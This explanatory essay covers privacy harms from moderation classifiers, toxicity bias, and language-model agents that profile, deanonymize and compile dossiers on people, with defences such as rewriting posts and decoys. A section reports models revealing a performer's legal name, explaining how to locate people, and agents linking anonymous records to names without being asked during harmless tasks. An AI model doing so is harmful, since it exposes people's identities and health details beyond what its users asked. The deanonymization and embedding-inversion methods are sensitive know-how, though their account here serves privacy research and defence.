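A user's past comments can also help predict their later behavior. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015), in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, studied people whom moderators had banned from the comment sections of three large websites. The banned users had concentrated their posts in fewer discussions and received more replies than other users. A classifier could often identify users who would later be banned from their first ten or so posts, and the number of those posts that moderators had already deleted was among the most useful predictors.

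The classifier predicted bans, which are decisions by moderators, so if moderators were harsher on some people than on others, it would have learned to predict bans for those people more often. The researchers also found that communities became less tolerant over time of users who were later banned, and that people whose posts were treated too harshly went on to write worse ones. A forum that watched a newcomer more closely because of an early prediction might therefore help make it come true.

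Later researchers looked for warning signs in how people write rather than in how moderators treat them. *Relationship Between Online Harmful Behaviors and Social Network Message Writing Style* (Sanchez Viera and Khoury, 2022) used differences in style to distinguish users who engage in behaviour such as cyberbullying from those who do not. It connected these differences to personality, including the Dark Triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy). Under this approach, someone who has never insulted anybody could still be labelled as writing like a psychopath.

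### Dark Triad scores from Facebook posts

In an article published online in December 2025 in the *Journal of Research in Personality*, Leberecht, Nedderhoff and colleagues compared how well seven automated methods estimate such traits. They used an existing collection of Facebook posts and questionnaire answers from paid volunteers. StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) reports that 38 of the original 304 people were excluded because they were minors, did not speak English or had written fewer than 100 words, which left 266.

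Each person contributed their 15 most recent status updates. Software counted words in various categories and measured emotional tone and vocabulary variety. Together with age and gender, this gave 144 features per person. Each method used these to estimate three questionnaire scores. The most accurate method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. It was clearly more accurate than the others in 15 of 18 comparisons.

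Swearing and words about perception and action were among the strongest signals of psychopathy. Estimates of narcissism relied about equally on language and on age and gender, while estimates of Machiavellianism relied more on age and gender. Two people who posted identical words could therefore get different Machiavellianism scores if one was older. The collection appears to be the one assembled by Garcia and Sikstrom (2013), who found that the content of status updates predicted psychopathy and narcissism, and that updates linked to these traits were odder and more negative.

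The study estimated questionnaire scores and did not diagnose anyone, so it cannot support the headline claim that AI can tell whether someone is a psychopath. Its main measure of error only allows comparisons between methods, so the best of the seven might still be too inaccurate to use on an individual. With 144 features for 266 people, a model can easily pick up chance patterns. The volunteers also all came from one website for paid online tasks. The researchers say that such a tool should give a person a hint and never apply a label, though they suggest that employers might one day use one to screen job applicants who consent.

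It is also unclear whether dark personality traits lead to toxic comments. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit users' questionnaire answers with their comments. A preprint of the article reports links between toxic language and both sadism and psychopathy. But according to PsyPost's *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity*, which describes the published version, people's self-reported dark traits did not predict how toxic their comments were or match the traits that software inferred from the text. The sample was small, and a weak association can easily appear or disappear depending on the analysis. For now, a moderator would learn more about how a user is likely to behave from their old comments than from an estimate of their personality.

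### Raters, identity words and dialect

Toxicity scores can reveal other things about a person more reliably than they reveal character, because the scores depend partly on who labelled the training data and whose language the labellers found normal. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people, who rated comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A classifier trained on average ratings will therefore miss some comments that the people most likely to be abused find threatening.

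Toxicity ratings also vary with the rater's politics. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Perspective's documentation does not describe its raters, so outsiders can measure the biases in its scores but cannot trace them to a cause.

Jigsaw's own researchers found one such bias. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in 2018 Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. A classifier can learn this error if the word "gay" appears mostly in insults in its training comments. Jigsaw published the problem and held a public competition to reduce it.

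Dialect has a similar effect. In 2019, Sap and colleagues documented that classifiers flagged African American English more often than other English. When they told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters called fewer of the African American English tweets offensive. The tweets had not changed, so at least part of the original difference came from the raters' unfamiliarity with the dialect.

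More recent tests have found that toxicity classifiers still flag posts by LGBTQ+ people and reclaimed slurs too often, and miss too much hatred aimed at marginalised groups. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and it scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Much of this evidence exists because Jigsaw documented Perspective unusually well, and Hartmann and colleagues caution against concluding that it was worse than products that nobody can inspect.

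A small bias in scoring individual posts can become a large bias in user records. Suppose everyone on a forum is equally polite, but the classifier flags 8 percent of posts in standard English and 12 percent of posts in African American English. The forum bans anyone with 15 or more flags in their first 100 posts. If flags are independent, it will ban 1.3 percent of users who write in standard English and 21.6 percent of those who write in African American English, a rate about 16 times as high. The gap grows because the ban applies only to users with unusually high flag counts.

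With the same numbers, a ban is also evidence of ethnicity. If one member in ten writes in African American English, they will make up 64 percent of those banned. Someone with only the list of banned usernames could guess each user's dialect with better than even odds. Real people differ in how rude they are and repeat themselves, so the true ratio would probably be smaller, but the effect does not require a large error. The embeddings that many classifiers use can reveal such traits more directly.

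### Unequal sanctions and unequal behaviour

Unequal numbers of flags do not prove that a classifier is biased, because one group may break the rules more often, and a fair system would then flag that group more often too.

The best-known evidence for this argument concerns misinformation and political leaning. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues followed politically active Twitter users after the 2020 American election. Twitter later suspended many more of the users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag than of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true even when a politically balanced group of ordinary people, or only Republicans, judged the quality of the sites. A policy against misinformation could therefore have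 produced unequal suspensions without any political bias.

The researchers could not see why Twitter suspended each account, so they showed only that neutral enforcement could explain the gap. Their argument is still strong because the judges of news quality had no reason to favour Democrats. A similar defence of a toxicity classifier would need an equally independent measure of rudeness. Counting the posts the classifier itself flagged in each group would assume that its flags are accurate, and labels from raters who misread a dialect would be little better.

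Differences in behaviour can't fully explain why text containing certain dialects or identity words gets higher toxicity scores. The sentence "I am a gay man" is not abusive, and Sap and colleagues changed raters' judgements of tweets without changing the tweets. A group may still post more abuse and also receive more false flags.

Which explanation is right matters less for privacy. If supporters of one party are suspended more often, a suspension is evidence of how someone votes, even if every suspension was deserved. Removing bias from a classifier would make the record fairer but would not stop the record from revealing group membership. How long platforms may keep such records and whether users can see them are legal questions.

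### When platforms report users to the police

Most toxicity flags have consequences only on the website, where the operator hides a comment or closes an account. But if a user appears to be planning violence, the company may have to decide whether to tell the police what the user wrote in private.

A mass shooting in Canada turned this decision into a public dispute. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother, and an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's misuse-detection systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

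About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations and some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by the law firm Edelson in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI told reporters that it refers users to the police when they pose an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. 1News (2026) reported that the company had not identified credible or imminent planning in this case. A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

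Teachers, pupils and a principal who had been at the school sued OpenAI in California on September 2. They alleged that the company knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked a report to the police, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this. British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

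On December 7, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits. It argued that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). Californian courts have recognised that duty since the Tarasoff case of 1976. A therapist knows each patient, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, which supports OpenAI's argument. This difference matters less once employees have read a particular user's conversations and disagreed about whether to call the police.

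OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs could cite the same figures as evidence of how many warning signs the company had. A banned user can open another account, and the shooter evidently kept using ChatGPT after her ban, since some of the exchanges concern updates from the autumn of 2025, months later.

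The conversations would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI misjudged the risk. A federal judge has refused to seal them as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions. That may settle the question, but it also means things a user typed to a chatbot in private can end up in a public court file.

Lowering the threshold for reports would catch more real plans and expose many more innocent people. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. A program that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. If human reviewers dismissed 99 percent of the false flags and 10 percent of the correct ones, the company would report 81 people who were planning an attack and about 1,000 who were not.

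These numbers are invented. The 1,000 people wrongly reported would include novelists, teenagers testing the software, and people with violent fantasies they will never act on. Some of the 81 correct reports could prevent killings, which is a strong reason to accept many false ones. But the police would also receive private conversations from the people wrongly reported, and an officer who cannot tell the two groups apart may keep a file on everyone reported.

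## Language models that profile whole accounts, and attempts to hide from them

A toxicity or depression classifier checks only for the trait its builder chose. A large language model can read everything an account has posted and answer an open question, such as what sort of person wrote it, and the answer may include traits that nobody thought to ask about. If the model can also search the web, it may find the writer's name.

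### How a profiler reads an account

The profiler first collects Dana's ten posts, with their dates and the forum each appeared in. It then extracts cues: Dana charges a car at work, drives a Rivian, spells "tires" the American way, has a landlord, goes to a gym and has a nephew who turned seven on a known date.

The model turns these cues into guesses. The spelling and the use of miles suggest the United States. Someone who calls a landlord a "total boomer" is probably under 60. A Rivian is an expensive car, so Dana may earn well, although people who earn well are less likely to rent.

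The model then checks the guesses against each other. People with good incomes often rent in cities where few can afford to buy, so Dana may live in one. This step can also change what the model concludes from the health posts. A program that counts words would add up the stomach, the headache and the tears as signs of depression. A language model can consider that nausea, headaches, broken sleep and crying at a commercial also fit early pregnancy, and that someone delighted about concert tickets has not lost interest in everything.

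Finally, the model writes a profile with a value, a confidence level and a reason for each trait. Dana's might list "lives in the United States" with high confidence and "possibly pregnant" with low confidence. If Dana is pregnant, a stranger may learn it from the profile before her family knows. If she isn't, the profile contains a false claim about her health, and the plausible reason given for it may convince a reader more than a score alone would.

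The simplest profilers do all of this in response to a single instruction, as GPT-4 did in a 2023 test by Staab and colleagues. The researchers randomly sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, about 11 per person, and spent roughly 112 hours labelling them by hand. GPT-4, the best model they tested, matched their label on its first guess about 85 percent of the time, and within its first three guesses about 95 percent of the time.

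Most of the labels were easy to work out, however. The researchers rated each label's difficulty from 1 to 5, and 74 percent of the 1,184 labels were rated 1 or 2. Nearly half concerned sex or location, and only 53 concerned income. The test is better evidence that models can pick up ordinary hints cheaply than that they can solve hard cases.

Later systems divide the work among agents, which are language-model programs that choose their own next steps and can use tools. Du, Li and colleagues introduced one such system, AutoProfiler, in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. It collects a pseudonymous user's public activity and extracts personal attributes from it.

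*GraphProfiler* stores every post as a separate file, and a language model lists the jobs, places, family ties and habits mentioned in each. The program joins these into a graph, a network in which every item and link can be traced to a post. It then queries the graph about one attribute at a time. To estimate age, for example, it looks up school years, career stage and children. The model has to cite the entries it relied on for each guess, and the program traces them back to the original posts.

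*GraphProfiler* compares this system with AutoProfiler and with a single instruction, using GPT-4o for all three. One test used invented people with labels for eight attributes. The other used 208 real Reddit users, whose age and sex the researchers took from labels displayed next to their usernames.

| Method | Correct, invented people | Correct, Reddit users | Reddit users processed |
|---|---|---|---|
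| Single instruction | 88.7% | 92.1% | 201 |
| AutoProfiler | 88.3% | 57.0% | 144 |
| GraphProfiler | 86.7% | 84.6% | 208 |

The simplest method, a single instruction, was the most accurate, and the elaborate ones differed mainly in how they handled long histories. AutoProfiler's accuracy of 57.0 percent counts the 64 users it could not process as failures. On the 143 users whom all three methods could process, AutoProfiler was right 82.2 percent of the time and the single instruction 94.8 percent. Newer models than GPT-4o accept much longer texts, so someone who wants only the profile has little reason to build a graph. The graph is more useful for finding out which posts to change.

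### Why researchers test on invented people

A public dataset of real profiles labelled with personal attributes would help researchers compare profilers, but it would also expose the personal information of everyone in it. Staab and colleagues therefore kept their Reddit data private and released 525 synthetic examples. SynthPAI, the collection of invented people in the comparison above, applies the same approach to whole comment histories. The test set drawn from it has 700 labelled attributes for 269 users.

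Synthetic data protects people, but it may make profiling look easier than it is. A language model writing as a nurse tends to mention things it associates with nurses, and another model trained on similar text will recognise them. Real nurses spend much of their time online discussing other things. Among *GraphProfiler*'s correct guesses, GPT-4o judged that the cited posts supported the guess in 88 percent of the synthetic cases but only 69 percent of the real ones. The real cases covered only age and sex, which may explain part of the gap.

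Real data has a different bias, because people who display their age and sex beside their username are not trying to hide them and may be less careful about other details too.

### From traits to a name

A few ordinary facts can single out one person. Suppose a model works out that Dana drives a Rivian and lives in a metropolitan area with a million adults. If one in 500 of them drives a Rivian, the list is down to 2,000 people. If Dana rents, as a third of them do, about 670 remain. If Dana also has a nephew who turned seven on the day of a post, which is true of one adult in 3,650, the expected number of other people who match is about 0.2, so Dana is probably the only one. These fractions are invented, and the facts are not really independent, but each new fact shrinks the list in the same way.

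In the best-known measurement of this effect, Latanya Sweeney found that the combination of postal code, birth date and sex is unique for 87 percent of Americans. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite her finding in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* to explain why pseudonyms still worked for so long. No directory lists people by car, tenancy and nephew, so an investigator would have had to spend hours searching for Dana, and few people are worth that effort to anyone. Lermen and colleagues call this protection practical obscurity.

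Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real identity or to another account. In two famous cases from the 2000s, this required specialists or patient journalists. Netflix had published customers' film ratings without their names, and in 2008 two computer scientists matched some of them to public reviews on the film site IMDb. AOL had released search histories with numbers in place of users' names, but some users' searches included enough local detail to identify them.

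Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated both attacks with language-model agents. In the Netflix test, an agent received the anonymous rating histories of 1,000 users and a few ratings from one of them, with errors added to the scores and dates. The agents had only general instructions to compare films, scores and dates. Given eight ratings, every method found the right user at least 97 percent of the time. Given only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time, Claude 4.5 53 percent, and the specialists' original method 56 to 60 percent, depending on its settings.

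For the AOL test, Ko and colleagues chose 40 search histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and let an agent search the web. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. One in four is not a typical rate, because they had picked promising histories. But once a history is linked to a name, anyone who has it can see that person's searches about illness, debt or divorce without using a classifier.

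### Naming the people behind accounts

Lermen and colleagues ran the largest tests on ordinary writing. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers had a model summarise each user's comments, removed names, handles and links from the summary, and gave the edited summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

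These users were easier to find than most because they had published their identities and so had little reason to be careful in their comments. Lermen and colleagues accept that the success rate may be lower for people who are hiding, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. If so, a smaller share of the agent's guesses about those people would be correct. Out of 1,000 Hacker News users like those in the test, the agent would name about 670 correctly and 74 incorrectly. If it correctly named only 100 of 1,000 more careful users and still made 74 mistakes, 57 percent of its guesses would be right.

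An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a pipeline that matches accounts against a fixed set of candidates. A language model summarises each account, and the program finds the candidates whose summaries have the most similar embeddings. A model then compares the leading candidates in detail, picks one and gives a confidence rating. The program reports the match only if that rating is high enough.

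When the researchers matched Hacker News users to LinkedIn profiles and required 99 percent of the matches to be correct, searching by embedding alone found 4.4 percent of the users. Adding the detailed comparison raised this to 45.1 percent, while a method adapted from the Netflix attack found 0.1 percent. Embeddings are good at finding people who resemble each other, such as all the database engineers in Denver who sail. Telling those engineers apart requires more specific evidence, such as one of them changing jobs in the week the account mentioned a new boss.

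At 90 percent precision, meaning that one in ten of the names it gave was wrong, the pipeline found 68 percent of people in the most favourable test. The best method without a language model found almost nobody at that precision. A larger pool of candidates offers some protection. According to iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each*, the researchers projected that the pipeline would find about 35 percent of people at the same precision with a million candidates. They also assumed in these tests that every account had a match among the candidates. A real attacker would often be searching for people who were not there, and any name the pipeline gave for them would be wrong.

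The most realistic evidence comes from interviews about how people use AI at work, which Anthropic published after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interviews with 33 of the scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two incorrectly. It gave no name for the other 22. Scientists are unusually exposed because a description of a research project can lead straight to a published paper.

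*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews, which also cover creative work and other occupations, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Most participants seem to have remained anonymous, but nobody outside Anthropic has a list of their identities, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The researchers therefore wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about known people, so that they could check every identification an agent makes.

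### From a name to a dossier

An investigator who has a person's name can search far beyond a single account. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news article about the study, that the agent started with the name and enough detail to rule out other people with the same name. It then searched social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search old data leaks. It had no access to closed government or company systems.

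The study therefore measures what an agent can find out from the whole web, not how much a person's own posts reveal. Some of the agent's methods did not involve reading posts. For example, it guessed the addresses of unlisted web pages and inferred where programmers lived from the time zones recorded with their code.

The researchers prepared dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs and completed a survey. Antipov reports that a typical dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Respondents rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80 percent found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and 27 percent rated the potential harm from disclosure as high.

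Many of these discoveries came from combining details that were harmless on their own. The agent compared the dates of one participant's relationships and found that two overlapped, which the participant confirmed was an affair. It worked out another participant's home address from the family's email domain, which was an abbreviation of the street name and house number. One dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution, health information about someone who had never agreed to be in the study.

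To compare the agent with people, Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators and asked 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual databases and AI tools. They spent about four hours on each volunteer and answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched their accuracy for $16. With a budget of $70 it answered 78 percent, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had.

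The sample was only seven people, and the investigators were at a disadvantage because they could not interview anyone or visit an address. Still, the volunteers' own estimates suggest a similar saving. Their median estimate was that a dossier like theirs would take a person 30 hours to produce. At the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour, that would cost about $2,160, roughly 22 times what the agent cost.

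About 97 percent of the volunteers also found at least one error in the dossiers, although in a detailed check of 20 dossiers, only about 3 percent of the claims were judged false and another 2 percent uncertain. These figures are compatible because a long dossier contains many claims. If a dossier makes 120 independent claims and each has a 3 percent chance of being false, the probability of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.97¹²⁰, or about 97 percent.

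Even rare errors can do harm. In one dossier the agent cast unfounded doubt on a volunteer's professional achievements, and a reader who had already confirmed dozens of other details would have good reason to share that doubt. The volunteers could spot such mistakes because they knew the truth, but an employer or a suspicious partner would miss them.

### Whether models refuse

Language models refuse some requests to profile or identify people, but not reliably. In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that most models answered their questions about Reddit users without objection. Lermen and colleagues' agents sometimes declined to identify someone, but iTnews reports that this was not a dependable safeguard. The agent may have refused to identify some of the 22 scientists it failed to name, since the published count does not separate refusals from cases in which it had no good guess.

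More recent models have still revealed personal information or explained how to find it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) includes 17 requests aimed at individuals, such as profiling an activist or classifying someone's political ideology. In reply to one plain request for a profile, ChatGPT explained how an investigator could combine public records, social media and data brokers' listings. CyberScoop also reported that Grok revealed a performer's legal name.

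It is hard to write a rule for when a language model should refuse to profile someone. People checking their own exposure would ask for the same profile as a stalker, and recruiters and journalists look people up every day. An outright ban would stop all of them, while a rule based on the user's stated purpose would stop only those who admitted a harmful one.

A model can also identify people when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks that involved two sets of records, one anonymous and one with names. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers asked for identities, GPT-5 found 19 of 20. A hospital analyst who asked for a summary of patient feedback could receive a patient's name without wanting it. Instructing the agents to respect privacy reduced the linking but made them worse at the task, presumably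 because the linking and the task both depend on comparing the same details.

### What writers can foresee

If models won't reliably refuse to profile accounts, people who want privacy have to control what their posts reveal. Daniel Paleka told CyberScoop that this is now much harder for anyone whose safety depends on nobody spending hours or days investigating them.

People are poor judges of what a language model can infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which personal attributes a model could infer from them. The participants did little better than chance. The task is hard because a writer has to think of every fact that a word might be connected to, including facts they take for granted. For example, a driver in Melbourne may mention a hook turn without knowing that the manoeuvre is unusual elsewhere and so hints at where they live.

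The participants then tried to rewrite the texts to prevent the model from making the inference, but succeeded in only 28 percent of cases. Most of them paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy because the new wording usually still contained the revealing fact. Replacing a specific detail with a general one worked better, as did making the text more ambiguous. ChatGPT's rewrites were more successful than the participants', while Rescriber, a tool made for removing personal information, was less successful.

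Study participants see one short text and know that it contains a risk. Dana would have to check years of posts with the same care, without knowing which trait a stranger might look for.

### Rewriting against an attacker

Conventional anonymization tools search for and delete names, addresses, telephone numbers and similar items. Staab and colleagues found that language models could still infer many attributes, including age and location, from slang and context in texts that these tools had cleaned.

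A language model can hide personal details better if it is used as both attacker and editor. One copy infers what it can about the writer from the text and identifies the words that led to each inference. Another copy rewrites those words. The two steps repeat until the first copy can no longer make a confident guess or further changes would ruin the text.

The comment about the hook turn is a good test. The table uses a shortened version of it, and the rewrites and the attacker's later guesses are invented.

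| Text | What the attacker can infer |
|---|---|
| I always get stuck at this intersection waiting for a hook turn. | Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre |
| I always get stuck at this intersection waiting to turn right. | A country that drives on the left, where a right turn crosses oncoming traffic |
| I always get stuck at this intersection on my way to work. | Probably not Britain, where most people would say "junction" |
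| I lose time at the same spot every morning. | A regular morning journey |

A conventional tool would leave the original unchanged because it contains no name or address. The loop removes the location in three rounds, but it also removes the point of the comment. Other drivers could have answered the first version with advice about hook turns, but the last version gives them little to respond to. A writer might stop at the second version, which hides the city and still describes the problem.

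Rewriting the comment helps only if the rest of the account is equally discreet. Hiding the writer's city, for example, achieves nothing if the same person complains about Melbourne's trams a week later. The attacker in the loop needs to see the whole history, including posts that look harmless separately. A model that rewrites everything will also smooth out the writer's spelling and punctuation. This removes more clues, since writing style is among the features that Lermen and colleagues extract from accounts, but it can also make a forum's members sound alike.

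The loop also cannot guarantee safety against a stronger model. It stops when its own attacker fails, but a newer model may succeed with the same text years later. Users who send their drafts to a commercial chatbot for anonymization disclose the original text to the company that runs it. A model on the user's own computer avoids this, but it is probably a weaker attacker than the models it has to guard against.

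### Deleting the posts that matter

Users may not need to rewrite most of their posts to hide from a profiler. *GraphProfiler* contrasts its approach with TRACE-RPS, a defence that rewrites a user's combined history without identifying which posts revealed the attribute. For the real Reddit users, GraphProfiler cited a median of 2.6 percent of a person's posts as evidence of age and 3.1 percent as evidence of sex. These users had written 450 comments each on average, so someone with a typical history might have to change only about a dozen comments per attribute.

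The cited posts seem to contain much of the evidence. Given only those posts, GPT-4o inferred the attribute correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent when given the same number of random posts by the same person. Two human readers, who did not know which posts the system had cited, rated the cited posts as supporting the inference in 85 percent of their judgements and the random ones in 33 percent. The two agreed only 72 percent of the time, so judging support is partly subjective.

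Deleting the cited posts therefore impaired the profiler far more than deleting random ones, but the citations cover only the evidence the model used, and the account may contain more. If Dana deleted the question about Rivian tires, a profiler could still use the complaint about the charger at work. She would have to run the profiler again after each round of deletions, and separately for every trait she wanted to hide. The tests with real users covered only age and sex, so they don't show whether evidence of political leaning or illness is as concentrated.

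Deletion also has no effect on copies. Anyone who downloaded the forum last year still has the original posts.

### Separate accounts and decoys

A writer can also spread their posts over several accounts so that no single account contains enough information to profile them. Lermen and colleagues tested a similar situation by splitting individual Reddit users' histories into two artificial profiles and trying to match them. When they divided users' comments between different film forums and required 99 percent precision, the pipeline matched only 2.8 percent of the pairs. When they divided users' histories by date instead, it matched more than a third at the same precision, according to iTnews.

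The difference suggests that replacing an old account with a new one offers little protection to someone who keeps writing about the same things. Keeping separate subjects in separate accounts may work better. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps apart, so both figures may overstate the danger. But a single slip, such as telling the same anecdote on both accounts, could link them permanently.

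Decoys instead add false clues. Since a misleading post cancels an equally strong genuine clue, Dana could offset the Rivian and the concert tickets by posting enthusiastically about things that Republicans mention more often. To stay hidden, she would have to keep posting decoys for as long as she kept posting genuine clues.

False clues can fool an agent. In one of the dossiers by Paleka and colleagues, the agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. Nobody had created the page to mislead an investigator, so a planned decoy could work at least as well if nothing else online contradicted it.

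But a profiler that checks its guesses against each other may detect a contradiction. If Dana claimed to live in Texas and then complained about snow every week in March, a model could discard the claim and might even infer that she had something to hide. Decoys also mislead other members of the forum, who would be replying to things that never happened. If a false remark about an illness did fool the profiler, it could end up in the writer's dossier as a fact.

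These defences do not cover what other people publish. One volunteer in the study by Paleka and colleagues was surprised that the agent had connected her with her father, because neither of them had mentioned the relationship in public. She could not have prevented this by rewriting or deleting her own posts.

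## What a classifier reveals besides its label

Dana can rewrite or delete her own posts, but not the records that a classifying service makes from them. Suppose her forum sends every private message to an outside company to check for signs of distress. Dana writes to a friend, "Can't face Monday again." The company's program returns a score of 0.81, and the forum shows Dana a helpline number. Her message may now exist in five forms.

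| Form | Contents | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | The message | Dana's friend, and staff with access at the forum and the company |
| Embedding | A list of numbers that represents the message | The company and any firm that hosts its database |
| Score | "Distress, 0.81" | The company, the forum and anyone the forum tells |
| Log entry | The time, an account number, the score and sometimes the text | Engineers at both firms, and courts that order its release |
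| Training example | The message with a label, if the company keeps it to improve the classifier | The company's researchers and labellers |

Ordinary web encryption protects the message only while it travels, because the company has to decrypt it before classifying it.

The readable text reveals the most. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a language model's first guess about a mental health attribute was right 74.6 percent of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.3 percent of the time. Text derived from a message can also reveal personal information. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found that a simple word-count classifier could infer patients' demographic traits from machine-written summaries of clinical notes better than chance, although the summaries seldom mentioned race. The classifier probably relied on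 clues such as medications and other illnesses.

A cautious company might therefore delete the text and keep only the embedding, which looks like meaningless numbers, but this protects Dana less than it seems to.

### Traits the classifier was not trained to find

A model trained for one task often also encodes unrelated traits, which researchers call overlearning. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a classifier to estimate people's ages from single tweets, using 46,000 tweets by 151 users. They then trained a second program to identify each tweet's author from the numbers the classifier computes just before its answer. It was right for 38 percent of tweets, compared with at most 7 percent for always naming the same author.

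Each author has one age, so the classifier may have learned to recognise authors as a way of guessing ages. That explanation works less well for another of their tests, in which a classifier predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Reviewers give many different ratings, yet the attacker could still identify the author from the numbers 33 percent of the time, against 16 percent for always guessing the most common author. In both tests the attacker had a short list of suspects and other texts by each, which made the task much easier than picking a stranger out of millions.

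Song and Shmatikov tried to stop the age classifier from revealing who wrote a text by training it against a second model, which was trained to identify authors, and penalising the classifier whenever the second model succeeded. This barely hid the authors' identities, since an attacker could still name the author 34 percent of the time, but it cut the accuracy of the age estimates from 76 to 58 percent. The method also requires the developer to list every trait to hide in advance and to have examples of each.

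General-purpose embeddings also contain information about the writer. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, the April 2026 study of Reddit comments, simple classifiers using embeddings scored an average of 0.232 higher in macro F1 than a program that always picks the larger group. The gain was 0.254 for gender, 0.248 for country, 0.242 for being under 25 and slightly less for four personality traits.

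These gains look larger than they are because the baseline is low. If two groups are the same size, always naming one of them gives a macro F1 of only 0.33. An average gain would bring a classifier to about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. The best result, a gain of 0.443 for identifying under-25s in a forum about bipolar disorder, would correspond to about 0.78.

Even these figures may be too high. The researchers tested only combinations of forum and trait that had looked promising in earlier runs. They do not say they kept each author's comments together in either the training or the test data, so the classifiers may have recognised individual authors. Some comments also stated the trait outright, as in "I'm a single male". The study had no labels for party or diagnosis, so it is only indirect evidence that embeddings reveal politics or illness.

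### Rebuilding the text from its embedding

An attacker may be able to recover the message itself, which researchers call embedding inversion. Early attacks on text recovered only an unordered collection of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). The method that changed this comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It searches for the text whose embedding is closest to the stolen one:

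x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen embedding, φ is the embedding model and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

Nobody can try every possible sentence, so the attacker trains a language model on many texts and their embeddings to make a first guess. The attacker then embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the wording. These steps repeat until the similarity stops rising. For Dana's message, the guesses might go as follows (the figures are invented):

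| Guess | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Mondays are hard to face | 0.90 |
| I can't face another Monday | 0.96 |
| Can't face Monday again | 1.00 |

At a similarity of 1 the attacker can be nearly certain, because different texts almost never have identical embeddings.

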